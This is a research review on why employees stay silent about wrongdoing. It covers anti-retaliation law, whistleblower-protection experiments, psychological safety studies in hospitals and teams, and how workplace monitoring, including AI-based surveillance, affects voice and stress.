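Under the American doctrine of *at-will employment*, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. Since 1970, federal law has given workers the right to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, but employers who punish them for complaining face no fine. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) cites a 1990 government report in which fewer than 10% of OSHA's own inspectors said that workers could definitely complain without fear of retaliation.

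State courts adopted the *public policy exception*, which allows employees to sue if they are fired for doing something that public policy protects. A 1973 case extended the exception to workers who claim compensation for an injury, and a 1981 case extended it to whistleblowers. Only California had adopted the exception by 1970, but 15 states had by 1980 and 42 by 1990.

Johnson and colleagues compared the change in injuries in states that adopted the exception with the change over the same years in states that had not. A court could adopt the exception only when a suitable case came before it, so the timing probably did not depend on how dangerous a state's workplaces were. Injury trends in the two groups of states also did not diverge before adoption.

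Injury rates fell by 11% to 13% after adoption. Most of the decline occurred by the following year, and it lasted at least five years. Workers hiding their injuries is unlikely to explain the decline, because the researchers counted OSHA inspections that followed a death or the hospitalization of at least three workers, and employers must report those events by law. The researchers found nearly the same result in separate records of workplace deaths.

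However, the researchers did not measure whether more people spoke up, and a fall in injuries does not show that they did. They argue that employers made workplaces safer because they expected protected workers to complain or claim compensation more often, which would make hazards more expensive. Some of their other results support this. Injuries fell further in unionized workplaces, where workers are more likely to know their rights and have help with a complaint. The severity of violations found in planned inspections outside construction fell by 13.5%, although that effect was small and not statistically significant in simpler versions of the analysis. Since the exception also covers injury claims, the study cannot show how much of the improvement is due to protecting whistleblowers.

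Laws that state legislatures passed against retaliatory firing had less effect than the public policy exception. Whistleblower statutes were associated with about 8% fewer injuries in the simplest comparison, but the result varied with the method, and statutes protecting injury claims had no detectable effect. Johnson and colleagues attribute the difference to penalties. An employee who sues under the public policy exception can win punitive damages, which are meant to punish the employer, while most of the statutes do not allow them. The few statutes that allow them reduced injuries more. A company's written promise not to retaliate resembles the weaker statutes if managers face no penalty for breaking it.

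### Protection in a laboratory experiment

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, ran an experiment at the University of Hamburg in which they could see all misconduct, including what nobody reported. They put 648 participants, nearly all students, in groups of four for each of 30 rounds. The employer in each group chose whether to break a rule, which earned the employer money at a bystander's expense. The employee chose whether to report, and then a prosecutor, who knew only whether there was a report, decided whether to investigate. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who then earned nothing in that round.

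Half of the employees were highly productive, so the employer lost money by dismissing them. The rest were less productive than a replacement, so the employer gained by dismissing them whether or not they had reported. Employers could dismiss anyone in one version of the game, but in another they could not dismiss an employee who had reported, even if the report was unfounded. Each version had 120 participants.

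| | No protection | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Highly productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Highly productive employees who reported when there was none | 14% | 38% |
| Less productive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| Less productive employees who reported when there was none | 23% | 81% |
| Prosecutors who investigated after a report | 93% | 65% |

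The clearest evidence of fear comes from the highly productive employees. Without protection, employers dismissed 30% of those who reported and 1% of those who did not, even though each dismissal cost the employer money. When protection removed that risk, these employees' reports of real misconduct rose by 25 percentage points. Their unfounded reports rose by 24 points, so the threat of dismissal had suppressed true and false reports about equally.

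Less productive employees had a different motive for reporting, which was to avoid being dismissed. Without protection they almost always lost their jobs, but with it they could stay by reporting something, whether or not it was true. With protection, their unfounded reports rose by 58 points.

Prosecutors responded by investigating less. The experiment's payoffs made an investigation worthwhile only if the prosecutor thought there was at least a two-in-three chance that the employer had broken the rule. If employers broke it half the time, then at the rates in the table, about 79% of reports would be true without protection, but only 61% with it, which is below the two-in-three threshold. The chance that prosecutors would investigate a given act of misconduct would fall from about 71% to 62%, even though employees reported more of it.

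In theory, the protection tested in the experiment should have helped to detect and deter misconduct, but Mechtenberg and colleagues found no improvement in either. In an earlier version of their paper, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), they attributed this to unfounded reports and found that the problem was smaller under stricter, "fact-based" protection. After further tests, they concluded in the 2020 version that unfounded reports were only part of the explanation.

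Real employees are probably less willing to file unfounded reports than the participants in the experiment were. Participants earned about 21 euros each, and the instructions called the two choices "circle" and "triangle" instead of naming any crime. They also changed groups every round, so nobody had to keep working with a person they had falsely accused. But the laws that the experiment imitates rarely punish someone whose allegation turns out to be wrong. Mechtenberg and colleagues note that OSHA dismissed 56% of the 27,921 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016. Many of those employees may have been telling the truth but unable to prove it.

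Employers that protect employees from retaliation will receive more reports, and they need the capacity to investigate them. Some of the additional reports will be weak. If investigators respond by taking all reports less seriously, employees will have less reason to speak up, even though they have less to fear.

### Is fear or futility the greater deterrent?

These studies all examine changes in how much employees had to fear from retaliation, not in their confidence that a report would lead to action, so they cannot show which affects silence more. Governments often alter benefits and employment law, but few events make an authority look more willing to act without changing anything else. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) examines one possible example, employee tips after OSHA publicizes its enforcement actions. It lists both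 fear of retaliation and uncertainty about whether regulators will investigate as reasons for silence. The two are hard to separate even here, because regulators also use press releases to promote their whistleblower programs, which could make employees feel safer as well as more confident that regulators will act.

Case histories do not favor either explanation. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled 30 people from public lists of notable whistleblowers and looked for what had held each of them back. Fear of retaliation was a factor in 13 of the 18 cases where they could tell (72%), and distrust that anyone would act was a factor in 12 of the 17 where they could tell (71%). But everyone in the sample spoke up anyway, so if one deterrent is better at silencing people completely, this sample would understate its effect.

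The question may not have a single answer, because the effect of fear depends on whether employees expect reporting to succeed. The engineer under close monitoring in the earlier example expects a benefit of 3 from reporting and a cost of 6.4, so she stays silent. If generous unemployment benefits halved her loss from punishment, the cost would fall to 3.7, which is still too high. If instead her company began to act on more reports and she raised her estimate of success from 0.3 to 0.4, the benefit would rise to 4, which is still too low. With both changes, the benefit would exceed the cost and she would report. A researcher who studied either change alone would conclude that it made no difference to her.

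The answer also depends on what researchers measure. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan found that belief in one's impact is more closely tied to speaking up, and psychological safety to holding back. This implies that studies counting how many suggestions people make will tend to favor futility as the explanation for silence, while studies of the worries people keep to themselves will tend to favor fear. An employer could therefore receive plenty of ideas and still not hear about a problem its staff are afraid to raise.

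Employees can also stay afraid after the risk of retaliation has fallen. In 2011 Detert and Edmondson described employees' untested beliefs that speaking up is unsafe. Someone who never speaks up never finds out whether her manager would have punished her, so she can keep believing it is unsafe even after a better manager arrives. This might be one reason reporting did not recover when retaliation fell in the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's surveys. Employees can also keep believing that speaking up is futile, unless they see what happened after other people's reports.

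Employees probably stay silent about everyday problems such as staffing more often because they think speaking up is futile than because they fear retaliation, since the worst likely outcome is that nothing changes. Fear probably matters more when a report accuses someone with power over the reporter's job. Fear of dismissal is estimated to suppress about a quarter of safety complaints, which is a substantial share, but futility could still be the bigger cause of silence about safety.

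### Where do suppressed concerns go?

Dahl and Knepper cite anonymous surveys in which at least 1 in 28 American workers reported being sexually harassed at work in a year. Only 1 in 11,000 filed a charge with the EEOC, or roughly one for every 390 people harassed. Some of the others will have told a manager, so the gap overstates how many stayed silent.

Some concerns surface in places where the employer cannot easily act on them. During the Great Recession, Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace" rose with unemployment, but the number of formal charges barely did. People search for many reasons, so this is only suggestive. Dahl and Knepper also cite a study by Sockin and colleagues, which found that where the law made nondisclosure agreements less restrictive, employees gave their companies lower ratings in online reviews and mentioned bullying or harassment more often.

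Other employees may resign instead of reporting, but there is little evidence on how often this happens. Beri and Baker found that at least 77% of the insiders in their sample first reported while they still worked for the organization, but people who left quietly would not have appeared on a list of whistleblowers. Near and Miceli expected people who could find other work to be more willing to report, but such people can also leave more easily without saying anything.

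The remaining possibility is that employees report outside the organization. In Near and Miceli's model, they may do this when managers ignore or punish them, and the case histories fit the model. Half of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers first reported inside the organization and half outside. At least 25 made their last report outside, so at least 10 of the 15 who began internally must have moved to an external channel. Beri and Baker cite Vandekerckhove and Phillips, who also found that whistleblowers turned to more independent recipients with each attempt.

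These cases cannot show how often internal reporting fails, because Beri and Baker included only people who reported, and mostly famous ones. A problem that a manager fixed after the first conversation would not enter the sample. The totals also don't show whether retaliation caused whistleblowers to go outside their organizations. Organizations retaliated against 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers, but some of that retaliation may have come after they went outside, in response to the publicity.

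Length of service may also affect whether employees report inside or outside the organization. *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents* (Vadera, Aguilera and Caza, 2009) reviewed research on who reports and found that longer-serving employees tended to report internally and newer ones externally, although several studies found no such link. One explanation is that newcomers do not know the internal channels or feel they have no influence over managers. An employer with many recent hires may therefore have more to gain from explaining how to report internally and what happens afterward.

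Not every concern an employer suppresses will reach a regulator. External complaints increased when unemployment benefits rose, so fear of dismissal had been suppressing those too. An employer that frightens its staff may push the most determined to complain externally, while many others tell nobody who could act.

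## What does research on psychological safety add?

The studies of unemployment benefits and employment law dealt with people who might lose their jobs. Research on psychological safety mainly examines smaller risks that also keep employees quiet, such as looking incompetent in front of colleagues or annoying a manager. It shows that willingness to speak up can differ widely between teams in the same organization, and that few reported problems can be a sign of fear. It offers much less evidence about dangers from outside the team, and most of the studies below cannot establish whether feeling safe causes people to speak up.

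### Why better-led hospital units recorded more errors

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson joined researchers who were counting medication errors in hospitals. She expected units with better teamwork to have fewer errors, and her part was to test this. The website Psych Safety describes the method in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, its summary of the resulting 1996 paper.

Trained investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. They read patients' charts and visited the units every day, and collected confidential written reports. Edmondson surveyed nurses, physicians and pharmacists about their unit and its nurse manager, and 159 of 289 replied. Another researcher, who knew neither the error counts nor the survey results, observed each unit and ranked all eight by how openly staff discussed mistakes.

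The counts ran from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, and units with better ratings tended to have higher counts. The correlation between a unit's error rate and its rating for the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74. The link grew slightly stronger when Edmondson adjusted for how ill each unit's patients were, so sicker patients did not explain it. She attributed it to staff in the better-led units being more willing to admit errors, so that the investigators heard about more of them.

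The way each error came to light supports her explanation. Psych Safety gives a correlation of 0.79 between coaching and errors known only because someone volunteered them. For errors that also turned up in charts, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Harmful drug reactions that involved no mistake, which staff had little reason to hide, were unrelated to the ratings. The observer's ranking of the units also closely matched their error counts, with one exception.

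The units differed in how managers treated mistakes. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, a nurse in one of the punitive units said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old". Nurse managers in the more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff.

Still, with only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance. When Edmondson measured willingness to report directly, its correlation with the error rate was 0.55, which was not significant either. She also could not know how many errors each unit really made.

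### What a fall in reports means

The number of reports depends on how many problems there are and on what share of them people report. The figures below are invented.

| | Errors made | Share reported | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful unit | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Open unit | 40 | 80% | 32 |
| Open unit after better training | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Open unit after a punitive manager arrives | 40 | 40% | 16 |

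A hospital director who saw only the last column would think the open unit was more dangerous than the fearful one. She also could not tell whether better training or a punitive manager had reduced the number of reports, because each halves it.

When staff report very few errors, a small change in their willingness to report can affect the number of reports far more than a change in the number of errors. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a comparison at Brigham and Women's Hospital in which independent reviewers found about 1,000 errors for every one that staff reported. At that rate, reporting two errors in a thousand instead of one would double the number of reports with no increase in errors.

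An employer can learn more by comparing reports with a count of problems that does not depend on employees speaking up. The engineer's company could inspect a random sample of valves each quarter for missing pressure tests. If inspectors kept finding the same number of missing tests while reports of them halved, employees would probably have become less willing to report. This works only for problems that leave evidence, which a manager's private threat to an employee may not.

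### A scale for psychological safety

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) presents a scale for measuring psychological safety, a term Edmondson did not use in the 1996 paper. She developed the scale at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees, where she asked team members to rate the accuracy of seven statements from 1 to 7. One is "It is safe to take a risk on this team." Agreement with another, "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you," indicates less safety. Others are about whether it is difficult to ask teammates for help and whether people sometimes reject others for being different.

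The 427 people who replied worked in 51 teams, including sales, production, management and product-development teams. Two or three managers from outside each team who received its work rated its performance and its *learning behavior*, which includes asking for feedback, seeking information and speaking up to test assumptions.

Members of the same team tended to agree about how psychologically safe their team was. About 39% of the variation in individual answers came from differences between teams, which supports treating psychological safety as a property of the team. A company-wide average can therefore hide a few teams in which people are afraid.

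In Edmondson's study, teams with higher psychological safety showed more learning behavior. The correlation was 0.80 when members rated their own team's learning behavior and 0.60 when managers outside the team rated it. Teams whose members reported more learning behavior also received higher performance ratings from those managers, with a correlation of 0.52. Once Edmondson took learning behavior into account, psychological safety had no significant link of its own with performance. This fits her theory that psychological safety improves a team's performance by encouraging learning behavior.

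Her interviews help show what the scores mean. Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, a summary of the study, describes a team that stained furniture parts. When someone pointed out a drip, members had once looked for a fault to hold against that person, but now they thanked them. A publications team scored 3.9 on psychological safety, while two others with the same design and resources scored 5.0 and 5.9. A member of the lowest-scoring team said the leader did not want to know when things went badly.

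The study also bears on whether fear or futility matters more. Edmondson expected people to admit errors if they believed that the team would not reject them and that it could make good use of the information. She measured the second belief with a scale of confidence in the team, which included statements such as "Achieving this team's goals is well within our reach." Once she accounted for psychological safety, this confidence had no significant link with members' own ratings of learning behavior, though it still had a weaker link with the managers' ratings.

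That may still be compatible with the surveys in which employees blamed futility more often than fear, because confidence that a team can meet its goals is different from confidence that a manager will fix a reported problem. Engineers might be sure of delivering their valves on time because their manager lets them skip the tests. The scale for confidence was also less reliable than the one for safety, which would have made any link with confidence look weaker.

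### Rank and leaders' behavior

People lower in a hierarchy tend to feel less safe, but this depends partly on their leaders. Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making it safe*, surveyed staff of 23 neonatal intensive care units. As they predicted, physicians felt safest, followed by nurses and then respiratory therapists. The effect of rank varied between units, depending on *leader inclusiveness*, meaning leaders' words and actions that invite and show appreciation for other people's contributions. Staff with more inclusive leaders felt safer, and those who felt safer were more involved in improving their unit's care.

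Low rank can keep someone from speaking up even when the stakes are very high. The University of Washington's *Creating a Climate of Learning and Innovation in Organizations* recounts an example from Edmondson. Eight days before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing all seven astronauts, an engineer named Rocha had a chance to speak up but didn't. He later explained that he was "too low down", and held his hand above his head to show where the leader of the mission management team ranked. He mentioned no threat from her or anyone else in that explanation.

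Examples of inclusive leadership include asking team members for input, explaining the reasons for key decisions and admitting uncertainty, according to Carnegie Mellon University's account of research on intensive care teams. Staff with more inclusive leaders felt safer, while those under more job strain felt less safe.

Leaders' actions also have to match what they say. Researchers in Belgium surveyed 54 nursing teams in four hospitals about whether head nurses acted in line with what they told staff about safety. According to Infection Control Today's *Patient safety improves when leaders walk safety talk*, the researchers returned to the subject of error reporting six months later. McKnight's *Study finds medical error reduction trigger* reported that teams had lower error rates when their managers' actions matched their words. The delay makes this stronger evidence than a single survey,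 because the later errors could not have influenced the earlier answers. A lasting difference between the teams, such as better staffing, could still explain both the managers' consistency and the lower error rates.

The Belgian result seems to conflict with the 1996 study, in which better-led units recorded more errors. Both could be right, because a good leader may reduce errors while increasing the share that staff report. The number of recorded errors could therefore rise or fall. If staff are more willing to report to a manager they trust, a low count under that manager is more reassuring than the same count under a manager they fear.

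Even staff who feel safe may say little if they have no time. Tucker and Edmondson observed 26 nurses in nine hospitals and found that each ran into a problem, such as missing supplies, about once an hour. The nurses worked around 93% of these problems and told someone who might be able to address the cause in only 7% of cases. Fear probably doesn't explain most of this silence, since a nurse risks little by mentioning that supplies have run out. The nurses were busy, and their profession valued people who solved problems alone. In the decision rule, the effort of reporting, c, can outweigh the benefit when each problem is small.

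### When the same people rate safety and voice

In many studies, the same employees report both how safe they feel and how much they speak up. In *Exploring the Influence of Ethical Leadership on Voice Behavior*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) surveyed 308 employees of a state-owned Chinese telecommunications company about both, and about their leader's ethics. They concluded that ethical leaders encourage employees to speak up by building better relationships with them, which also make employees feel safer. In *How Safety Climate Impacts Safety Voice*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022) also used questionnaires to study how employees speak up about hazards. They found that employees spoke up more where the company gave safety a higher priority, and that psychological safety statistically accounted for part of this link.

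Answers to the same questionnaire can be correlated for reasons unrelated to speaking up. A person who is happy at work may answer every question favorably. If general contentment accounted for 30% of the variation in safety scores and 30% of the variation in voice scores, and nothing else connected them, the two scores would still have a correlation of 0.3.

Hu and colleagues tested whether a single factor could explain all the answers, found that it could not, and concluded that their study did not have this problem. But the test rules out only the extreme case, in which one influence explains nearly everything, so contentment could still raise all the scores somewhat. Edmondson ran a similar test on her 1999 survey, and although the survey passed, she still considered this kind of bias a concern.

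Her results give a rough idea of how large the bias might be. The correlation of 0.80 between members' own ratings corresponds to 64% of the variation in learning behavior, while the correlation of 0.60 with outside managers' ratings corresponds to 36%. Shared bias could account for much of that drop, but some of it may arise because outside managers see less of what team members do.

Survey questions about psychological safety can overlap with questions about voice. One statement on Edmondson's psychological safety scale is that members "are able to bring up problems and tough issues", which nearly describes voice. A correlation between this scale and a measure of voice is therefore partly due to both measuring the same thing.

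Even accurate survey answers would not show whether feeling safe came before speaking up, since people who speak up and come to no harm may feel safer afterward. Edmondson expected psychological safety and learning behavior to reinforce each other, but could not test this with a survey taken at one time.

Fear may also distort the answers. The researchers promised the telecommunications employees confidentiality, but the employees filled in individually coded questionnaires in their company's conference room. Employees who doubted the promise had a reason to say that they felt safe and spoke up often.

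Pooling many studies does not remove these faults. *Weaponizing the Appraisal* (Mohiya, 2026) cites a 2017 meta-analysis of 136 studies by Frazier and colleagues, which found that psychological safety was a robust predictor of organizational outcomes. Averaging many studies reduces chance error, but it does not remove any bias that most of them share.

### Can a team be too safe?

More psychological safety may not always improve a team's work. Discussing errors and seeking feedback take time, and Edmondson thought that a team on a machine-paced assembly line would gain less from them than a team designing a new product. Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli later reported nonlinear relationships between psychological safety and performance in *The Limits of Psychological Safety* (2023). In such a relationship, the benefit of additional safety can shrink or even reverse.

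Performance is a poor measure of the value of reporting danger, though. A team that spends many hours on false alarms may be less productive than other teams but catch a fault that would have killed someone.

A greater worry is that people can feel safe in a team that hides something from everyone else. Suppose the engineer's whole team agreed to skip the pressure tests. They could discuss it freely, admit mistakes to each other and ask each other for help, and so rate their team highly on most of the scale. They might still tell no one outside the team.

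### Danger from outside the team

The statements on Edmondson's scale concern the team and its members. An insider-risk program acts through people outside the team, such as security staff who read access logs, lawyers who judge whether a disclosure broke an agreement, and executives who decide whom to dismiss, so an employee can trust all her teammates and still fear an investigation.

Edmondson's interviews include a case in which some members of a product-development team wanted to carry out their assignment without questioning it. A colleague explained that they worried about "getting their hands slapped by management".

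Mohiya found a more severe example in a large Saudi multinational, using 39 interviews and 197 posts from the company's internal platform. Supervisors used performance ratings to pressure employees to comply. Employees had seen others suffer retaliation and deliberately withheld their own concerns in response. The company formally prohibited such treatment, but employees saw that it didn't keep its promises and drew conclusions about whom it would protect. A study of one company cannot show how common this is, but it does show how fear can come from appraisal and complaint systems that an employee's teammates do not control.

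Under the decision rule, an employee may stay silent even if her team is safe. Suppose the engineer thinks that, if her employer identifies her, there is a 2% chance her own team would punish her and a 25% chance someone outside it would. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one punishes her is 1 − 0.98 × 0.75 = 0.265. Under close monitoring, her expected cost is 0.9 × 0.265 × 20 + 1, or about 5.8, compared with a benefit of 3. If her team would never punish her, her expected cost would still be 5.5, so she would stay silent.

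A safe team could still help her in ways this calculation leaves out. She could ask colleagues whether the test was really missing, and her manager might fix the problem before it reached anyone else. A manager with more standing could also take the concern to executives without naming her.

The wider organization may affect how safe a team feels. In the 1999 study, psychological safety correlated at 0.70 with company support, which included getting the information the team needed and not being "kept in the dark" about future plans. An insider-risk program that restricts access to files could therefore make teams feel less safe, even if it never investigates anyone. This is a guess from a single survey, and Edmondson called her findings on the sources of psychological safety tentative.

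An employer that wants to know whether its insider-risk program frightens people would have to ask about the program directly. It could adapt the scale to ask separately whether teammates, senior managers, lawyers and security staff would hold a report against the person who made it. If only security staff scored badly, training team leaders to be more inclusive would not address the cause.

Employees also need to know what the employer will punish. When Morath, the chief operating officer of a children's hospital in Minneapolis, introduced blame-free reporting of medical errors, she also publicized the conduct that would still bring punishment, including reckless behavior, alcohol use and knowingly working far beyond one's competence. Edmondson reasoned that people do not feel safe if they cannot tell which behavior is acceptable. An employer with secrets to protect could similarly tell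 staff which disclosures they may make, and to whom, before anyone has a concern to raise.

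## Does monitoring at work reduce speaking up?

Monitoring may make some employees less willing to offer ideas, but there is little direct evidence, and none of it covers reports of danger or wrongdoing. Researchers have more often measured how monitoring affects stress, job satisfaction and performance, and found small effects or none on average. Most of them studied employers who track how hard people work. An insider-risk program looks for theft and leaks instead, so it may put less daily pressure on employees but frighten them more when they have something to report.

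### Surveillance and suggestions in two German industries

In *Big brother is watching you*, Kensbock and Stöckmann (2021) surveyed 100 employees of German publishing and travel companies, two industries that digital technology has disrupted. They asked how much digital technology had changed the company, how keen employees were to learn new skills, and how often they gave managers their opinions about the company, their team or their own job. They measured perceived surveillance by asking how much employees agreed with one statement about feeling constantly watched through technology at work.

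Kensbock and Stöckmann start from self-determination theory, which holds that people naturally want to learn and improve things but lose some of this motivation when they feel controlled. They cite a 1975 experiment in which Lepper and Greene told some participants that a supervisor would watch them through a television camera. Those participants seemed less interested in the task for its own sake. Kensbock and Stöckmann therefore expected digital change to make employees more eager to learn, which would lead them to speak up more, and expected surveillance to weaken the link between digital change and learning.

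The results fit this model. Each extra point on the seven-point scale for digital change went with 0.17 more points of interest in learning, and each extra point of that interest went with 0.30 more points on the five-point scale for voice. Multiplying the two gives the effect of digital change on voice through learning, 0.17 × 0.30 = 0.05. Each extra point of perceived surveillance weakened the link between digital change and learning by 0.15. In the table, "low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

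| Perceived surveillance | Extra voice, through learning, per point of digital change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| Low | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| High | −0.02 | −0.10 to 0.07 |

Among employees who felt little surveillance, moving from the bottom to the top of the digital change scale would correspond to a voice score 0.66 points higher (6 × 0.11). Digital change had no clear link to voice among employees who felt a lot of surveillance.

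This result concerns how strongly digital change is associated with speaking up, so it does not show that employees who feel watched speak up less overall. The two groups could speak up equally often on average if, for example, watched employees spoke up at the same rate however much their company changed, while unwatched employees spoke up less than that in companies that changed little and more in companies that changed a lot.

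The survey has other weaknesses. As in many studies of psychological safety, the same people answered all the questions at the same time. Kensbock and Stöckmann sent the survey to 721 people who had expressed interest, but only 181 completed it, and they excluded 81 of those, who were executives. The questions about voice covered opinions on everyday work matters, not reports of danger or wrongdoing.

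Employees' voice can also affect monitoring. O'Brady, Doellgast and Starcevic (2025) compared telecommunications call centers in Canada, the United States and Germany, and found that strong collective voice, especially when backed by institutional power, limited how intensely employers monitored and disciplined remote staff. If a survey finds more silence in closely monitored workplaces, the reason might therefore be that employees there never had enough say to limit the monitoring.

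Monitoring may also discourage employees from speaking up for reasons other than fear. *Algorithmic Management and Acquiescent Silence* (2026), about small and medium-sized manufacturers in Malaysia, focuses on futility. Algorithmic management means using software to allocate tasks, monitor performance and evaluate staff. An employee whose tasks and ratings come from software may doubt that her manager could change them, and so see no point in complaining. Closely monitored employees might also assume that their employer already knows about a problem.

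### Fewer ideas but more complaints

Schlund and Zitek (2024) ran four experiments to test whether people react differently to surveillance by AI and by a person, reported in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*. Two of the experiments measured participants' behavior as well as their reported feelings.

In the first of these laboratory experiments, 157 students worked in groups on Zoom to develop themes for a theme park. The researchers told some groups that a research assistant would monitor and evaluate them, and others that an AI would. The "AI" was a Zoom account the researchers had created. After three minutes, every group received a message that it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone listing attractions for the park, and could later comment on the study.

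The research assistant had spoken to the students and left the room between visits, while the AI account had stayed and sent written messages. Schlund and Zitek repeated the experiment with 117 participants and removed these differences.

| | Human surveillance | AI surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: ideas per student | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| First experiment: students who criticized the surveillance | 6.6% | 30.9% |
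| Repeat: ideas per participant | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| Repeat: participants who criticized the surveillance | 0% | 11.7% |

Participants under AI surveillance produced fewer ideas but complained more. Complaining to researchers who could change their methods is a form of speaking up, so surveillance did not simply make people quieter. However, the researchers invited comments, and the participants had no job to lose. An employee who criticizes her company's monitoring may fear that security staff will watch her more closely afterward. The experiments also cannot show whether people under surveillance would speak up about anything other than the surveillance.

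Neither experiment included an unmonitored group, so we cannot tell whether AI surveillance reduced the number of ideas or a human observer encouraged students to produce more. The results therefore don't show whether an employer would hear more ideas if it stopped monitoring altogether.

It is also unclear why the groups differed. Schlund and Zitek expected people under AI surveillance to feel less autonomy and resist in order to regain it. Participants in the repeat did report less autonomy under AI surveillance than under human surveillance (3.9 versus 4.6 on a seven-point scale), but autonomy did not predict how many ideas they produced. The researchers concluded that autonomy helped explain the complaints, but only seven people complained. Because all seven were under AI surveillance, the statistical model could not reliably estimate how much of the difference in complaints came from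 autonomy. One student in the first experiment gave a simpler explanation for the shortage of ideas, saying that the AI's messages made the task "more stressful and less creative".

In another of the experiments, 107 people recalled being monitored by AI and by a person in their own lives. They wanted to resist the AI more, with an average score of 3.5 out of 7 compared with 2.9 for the person. Schlund and Zitek's measure of resistance combined open criticism with gaming the system, avoiding it and looking for another organization. A higher score could therefore mean that people wanted to speak up, quietly evade the monitoring or leave.

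### Stress, performance and rule-breaking

There is much more research on monitoring and other outcomes than on monitoring and speaking up. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 233 results from 70 independent samples. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.10 with job satisfaction and 0.11 with stress, so it accounts for about 1% of the variation in either. Its correlation with performance was −0.01, which is practically zero.

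These averages could hide larger effects in particular workplaces. Siegel and colleagues found signs that performance targets and feedback worsen the harm to employees, and that laboratory studies underestimate the effects in real workplaces. An underestimate would be unsurprising, since one laboratory study had undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. The field studies are limited too, because many took place in call centers, where the work is highly standardized. Siegel and colleagues also planned to test more conditions that might change the effects, but too few studies existed.

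If monitoring increases stress, it could reduce speaking up, because tired or hurried employees may stop mentioning problems. Tucker and Edmondson observed that hospital nurses worked around most of the problems they met, partly because they were busy. Monitoring with strict targets could similarly raise c, the effort of reporting in the decision rule, since an employee who stops to report a fault may miss her target. But this is an inference from separate studies, and the correlation of 0.11 suggests that the average effect would be small.

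Monitoring also had a small positive correlation (0.09) with counterproductive behavior, such as wasting the employer's resources, working less than agreed or humiliating colleagues. Employers often monitor staff to prevent such behavior. Employees may see monitoring as a sign of distrust and treat the employer badly in return, or employers may install more monitoring where people already misbehave.

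An experiment can help separate these explanations because the researcher decides who is under surveillance. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues ran a survey and an experiment on this question. In a 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article, they argue that monitoring makes employees more likely to break rules (cited in Brinson and Amini, 2024, *Electronic performance monitoring*). If so, close monitoring could create more misconduct to report. It could also make employees who have broken a minor rule reluctant to report something much worse, for fear of drawing attention to themselves.

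Monitoring may also lead people to hide good practices. In a field experiment Bernstein published in 2012, factory workers concealed useful ways of working when managers could observe them. According to Kensbock and Stöckmann's summary, privacy encouraged the workers to experiment and solve problems, and their performance improved. To share a better method, a worker may have to admit that she departed from the official one. If she expects managers to punish her for that, she will probably keep the method to herself, and managers will see only people following the procedure.

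Bernstein's experiment may be the strongest evidence that observation can keep useful information from managers, because it changed workers' conditions in a real factory. However, the observers were people, and the workers hid their own methods rather than other people's wrongdoing. An engineer who reports that a colleague skipped a test faces different risks from one who admits she changed the test herself.

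### Does the purpose of monitoring matter?

Employees may object less to monitoring when they benefit from it. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine selling products by telephone for a company that analyzed a sample of their calls. Some read that the company would use the analysis to evaluate them, and others read that the company would use it to give them feedback to help them develop.

| Purpose | Intention to quit under human surveillance (out of 7) | Intention to quit under AI surveillance (out of 7) |
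|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Development | 4.6 | 4.3 |

The purpose of the monitoring made more difference than whether a person or an AI did it. When the purpose was developmental, participants were no less accepting of AI than of a person. But they read a single description of the company's purpose and had no reason to doubt it. Real employees may have seen an employer use data in a disciplinary hearing that it had collected for coaching.

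For *An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (2025), Siegel, König and Jörg surveyed 391 blue-collar workers (the abstract gives 365) at 29 organizations in southwest Germany. They asked which of 15 kinds of monitoring the workers' employers used, such as recording how fast they worked. Workers reported an average of 5.7 kinds.

Employees were more stressed in organizations that used more kinds of monitoring. Each additional kind was associated with stress 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18). The study found no clear link between monitoring and satisfaction or engagement, whether it compared organizations or employees within the same organization, and it did not measure whether employees spoke up.

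Believing that monitoring served their development did not reliably protect employees. In comparisons between organizations, additional monitoring was associated with lower satisfaction and engagement where staff held this belief, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Among colleagues at the same organization, the effect on engagement was very small but in the predicted direction. Believing that the employer used monitoring to control them made no clear difference to the effect of each additional kind of monitoring.

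Within organizations, however, employees who saw monitoring as a means of control reported more stress (correlation of 0.40) and less satisfaction (−0.36). Stress had a correlation of only 0.13 with the number of kinds of monitoring. So employees' beliefs about their employer's motives may matter more than how many kinds of monitoring the employer uses. But stress may also make employees more suspicious of those motives.

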